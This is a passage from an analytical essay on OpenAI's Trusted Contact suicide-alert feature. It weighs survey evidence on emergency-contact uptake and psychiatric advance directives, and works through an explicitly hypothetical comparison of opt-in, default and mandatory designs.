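No figure for Trusted Contact seems to have appeared since. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026. The company hasn't listed the statistics it will include, and the report may deal mostly with violence. The most useful figure would be the share of users with an accepted contact among those whose conversations the software flags for suicide risk. The share among all users could be high even if hardly anyone in danger had signed up.

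Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, whose peer groups had wanted such an option, found it simple to set up but thought the steps might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset.

Jennifer Lockman expected people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be more reluctant, and she wasn't sure that a chatbot's nudge could overcome their feeling that they are a burden. She still saw the feature as another chance for human connection.

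These are reasons to ask early, while the form is easy to fill in and the request feels ordinary. But the feeling of being a burden can last for months, so the woman in the invented conversation might leave the box empty even on a good day.

### How many people prepare for an emergency

Many phones can store emergency details that a stranger can read without the passcode. Kaczmarek, Andruszkow and colleagues surveyed 192 accident patients at a German university hospital (*Notfall-Apps*, 2020). Only 10% had filled in these details, and 41% had never heard of the feature. Once they knew about it, 60% said they would use it.

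It is easier to say so in a clinic than to do it at home. The researchers also questioned 30 people who had survived severe multiple injuries. Eleven said the accident had changed their view of such apps, but only two had turned one on afterwards. If a severe accident prompts so few people to fill in a form, a company shouldn't expect many users to look for Trusted Contact after a bad night.

Uptake was higher at an American trauma center, where Vella, Li and colleagues surveyed patients, relatives and staff for *Unlocked yet untapped* (2020). Of the 306 respondents who owned a smartphone, 51% knew about the emergency feature and 31% had set it up. Staff were hardly more likely to have set it up than patients and relatives (32% versus 29%), although many staff had treated unconscious people. Respondents who knew about the feature but hadn't used it most often said they hadn't thought about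 it. Privacy was another common reason. A well-timed question could help people who hadn't thought about the feature, but it would do little for those worried about privacy.

Setting up Trusted Contact is harder than filling in a phone's emergency page, because the contact has to accept and the invitation raises the subject of suicide. A feature in the settings probably wouldn't reach even the German figure of 10% without a lot of promotion.

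Psychiatric advance directives are closer in purpose. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons* cites a survey of 1,011 people who used mental health services in five American cities, in which 66% to 77% would have wanted a directive if someone helped them write it. Only 4% to 13% had one, according to *Why have I not been told about this?*, a study of people with bipolar disorder.

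British surveys show a similar gap. *Advance decision-making in mental health* reports that 74.1% of 544 people with bipolar disorder in England and Wales thought advance planning was important, but only 4% to 11% had used any of the legal means available. In another survey, 69% of 932 subscribers to the charity Bipolar UK wanted to make a plan with a psychiatrist that would bind them later. Many people who expect future crises would apparently accept a firmer commitment than Trusted Contact, which they can cancel at any time.

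The main obstacle seems to be a lack of help. *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* found that most people who want to make an advance statement need support to complete it. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* identifies reluctance among professionals as another obstacle.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* reports a randomized trial of 394 people in which peer workers, who have usually lived with mental illness themselves, offered to help one group write a directive. Within a year, 54.6% of that group had completed one, compared with 7.1% of the control group. People offered help were also less likely to be admitted to a hospital against their will (27.0% versus 39.9%).

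A pop-up in ChatGPT would probably raise enrollment much less than an hour with a peer worker. But groups like Whiteside's could help members set up Trusted Contact, and a clinician could do it with a patient while they write a safety plan. This help would also address Lockman's concern that a settings page can't help people decide whom to choose. It would reach only people already getting help, though, and Sophie Rottenberg's case shows that even someone with a therapist may hide the thoughts that would prompt the offer.

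### Why a default can't supply a contact

Research on American retirement plans shows that enrolling people by default can greatly increase participation. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began enrolling new employees in its plan unless they declined. Of those hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before.

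An employer can open a retirement account for an employee who does nothing, but OpenAI can't find the woman's sister without the woman's help. It could ask to import the emergency contact stored on her phone, but she may have chosen that person with a car accident in mind, and it could be a husband who frightens her. The contact would also have to accept, unless OpenAI dropped that requirement, which is one of the better parts of its design.

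Leaving a default setting untouched is poor evidence of consent. It isn't explicit consent under European law, and an American court might not accept it either. OpenAI's alerts to parents are on by default, but only once parent and child have linked their accounts. A workable default for adults would probably be similar. The company would ask users to name a contact, and alerts would be on for anyone who did.

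### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose 10,000 users are in danger and would normally tell the chatbot. The software catches 70% of them, reviewers confirm 90% of those cases, and 60% of the contacts respond in time. A user with a contact then has a 37.8% chance that the contact responds in time (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6). Suppose also that the system would send 1,000 false alerts about other users if everyone had a contact.

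The figures in this comparison are all invented inputs. Under opt-in, 2% of users have a contact. Under a default or a legal requirement, 80% do, but the legal requirement also leads 30% of the users in danger to stop confiding.

| | Opt-in | Default with an exit | Required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in danger who still confide | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Those who also have a contact | 200 | 8,000 | 5,600 |
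| Users whose contact responds in time | About 76 | 3,024 | About 2,117 |
| False alerts | 20 | 800 | 800 |
| Users in danger who stop confiding | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

Raising enrollment from 2% under opt-in to 80% under the default multiplies both the number of people helped and the number of false alerts by forty. Under either design, nearly four people in danger get a response for every false alert. Under the legal requirement, the figure is about 2.6, because fewer people in danger disclose it to the chatbot while the novelists still trigger false alerts.

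The 3,000 people who stop confiding in the chatbot may also lose the helpline number and the supportive reply. Under opt-in, a user with no contact can still get both.

If only timely responses counted, a mandatory design would do better than opt-in unless about 97.5% of users in danger stopped confiding. It brings a response to 2,041 more people than opt-in does, but it also leads 3,000 to stop confiding, and they lose both the conversation and the referral. If that loss harms a person more than about 68% as much as a contact's response would help, the mandatory design does worse overall.

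Nobody has measured that percentage, and it could reverse the ranking of opt-in and mandatory designs. If a visit from a sister often prevents an attempt and people ignore the helpline number, the mandatory design is much better. If a good conversation gets many people through the night and most contacts don't know what to do, opt-in could be better even though it brings help to only 76 people.

The example assumes that contacts respond equally often under every design, which favors the mandatory one. A law like China's doesn't ensure that contacts have agreed to the role or even know about it, so they may respond less often. If only 30% of them responded in time, the legal requirement would reach about 1,058 people, and the break-even point would fall from 68% to about 33%.

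The example also overstates how well the default would work. Some people would stop confiding under that design too, because they wouldn't notice that they could opt out or wouldn't trust the opt-out. And 80% is optimistic for any design in which the contact has to accept.

### A question that every user answers

A company could instead require every user to name a contact or choose "nobody" before continuing. Employers have required a similar choice about joining retirement plans. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), by the economist Gabriel Carroll and colleagues, found that making new employees state a choice raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points compared with waiting for them to sign up.

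Suppose this question gave 40% of the users in danger a contact who had accepted, but 5% stopped confiding because it reminded them that someone might be told. With the other inputs unchanged, about 1,436 people would get a timely response and 500 would stop confiding. The question would do better than opt-in even if losing a conversation did twice as much harm as a contact's response did good. It would also do better than compulsion if losing a conversation did more than about 27% as much harm as a response did good.

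The 40% is a guess, and much of the advantage depends on it. If only 10% ended up with a contact, about 359 people would get a response. The question would then do worse than opt-in if the harm of losing the conversation were more than about 57% as large as the benefit of a response.

It may be better to ask users to choose a contact after a week or two, because someone who has just installed ChatGPT to fix a cover letter will tap whatever dismisses the screen. Choosing "nobody" should take one tap, with no warning and no request for a reason. The company could ask again once a year, which would also let users replace contacts who have moved away or fallen out with them. It would have to ask existing users too.

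ChatGPT could still suggest adding a contact during a crisis, but because the contact has to accept first, this would mainly help in a later crisis. If the user says no, ChatGPT could suggest it again a few days later, when she may be calmer.

A legislature could require companies to ask users whom to alert in a crisis, and let users answer "nobody". That would stop a company from gaining an advantage by never asking, and it would respect an adult's refusal. It would not satisfy people who think a company must act whatever the user wants, because the user who most needs an alert may be the one who answers "nobody".

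OpenAI could also measure how many people the question discourages from mentioning suicide. It could ask a random half of its new users the question and compare how often people in each half later mentioned suicide. A clearly lower rate among those asked would suggest that the question discouraged them. The comparison would need only totals for each group, so nobody would have to read additional conversations.

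### Second accounts and other chatbots

None of these designs reaches a user who switches to an account or service it doesn't cover. When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, TechCrunch pointed out that one person can have several ChatGPT accounts. The woman could name her sister as her contact on her usual account in March and write about suicide from another in June. That way she would avoid the notice OpenAI sends to contacts who are removed.

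A second account is less useful if the law requires a contact for every account. A user could still give a false number, switch to a foreign service or download a model and run it on her own computer, where no company would see what she wrote. Some of the 3,000 silent users in the example might therefore still be confiding, perhaps in a chatbot with weaker safeguards. There seem to be no figures on how many people avoid mandatory alerts in these ways.

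A user who can choose "nobody" has less reason to look for such a chatbot. If she stays with ChatGPT, it can still ask whether she is safe and offer her a helpline. When she is feeling better, it can ask again whether there is anyone she would want alerted.
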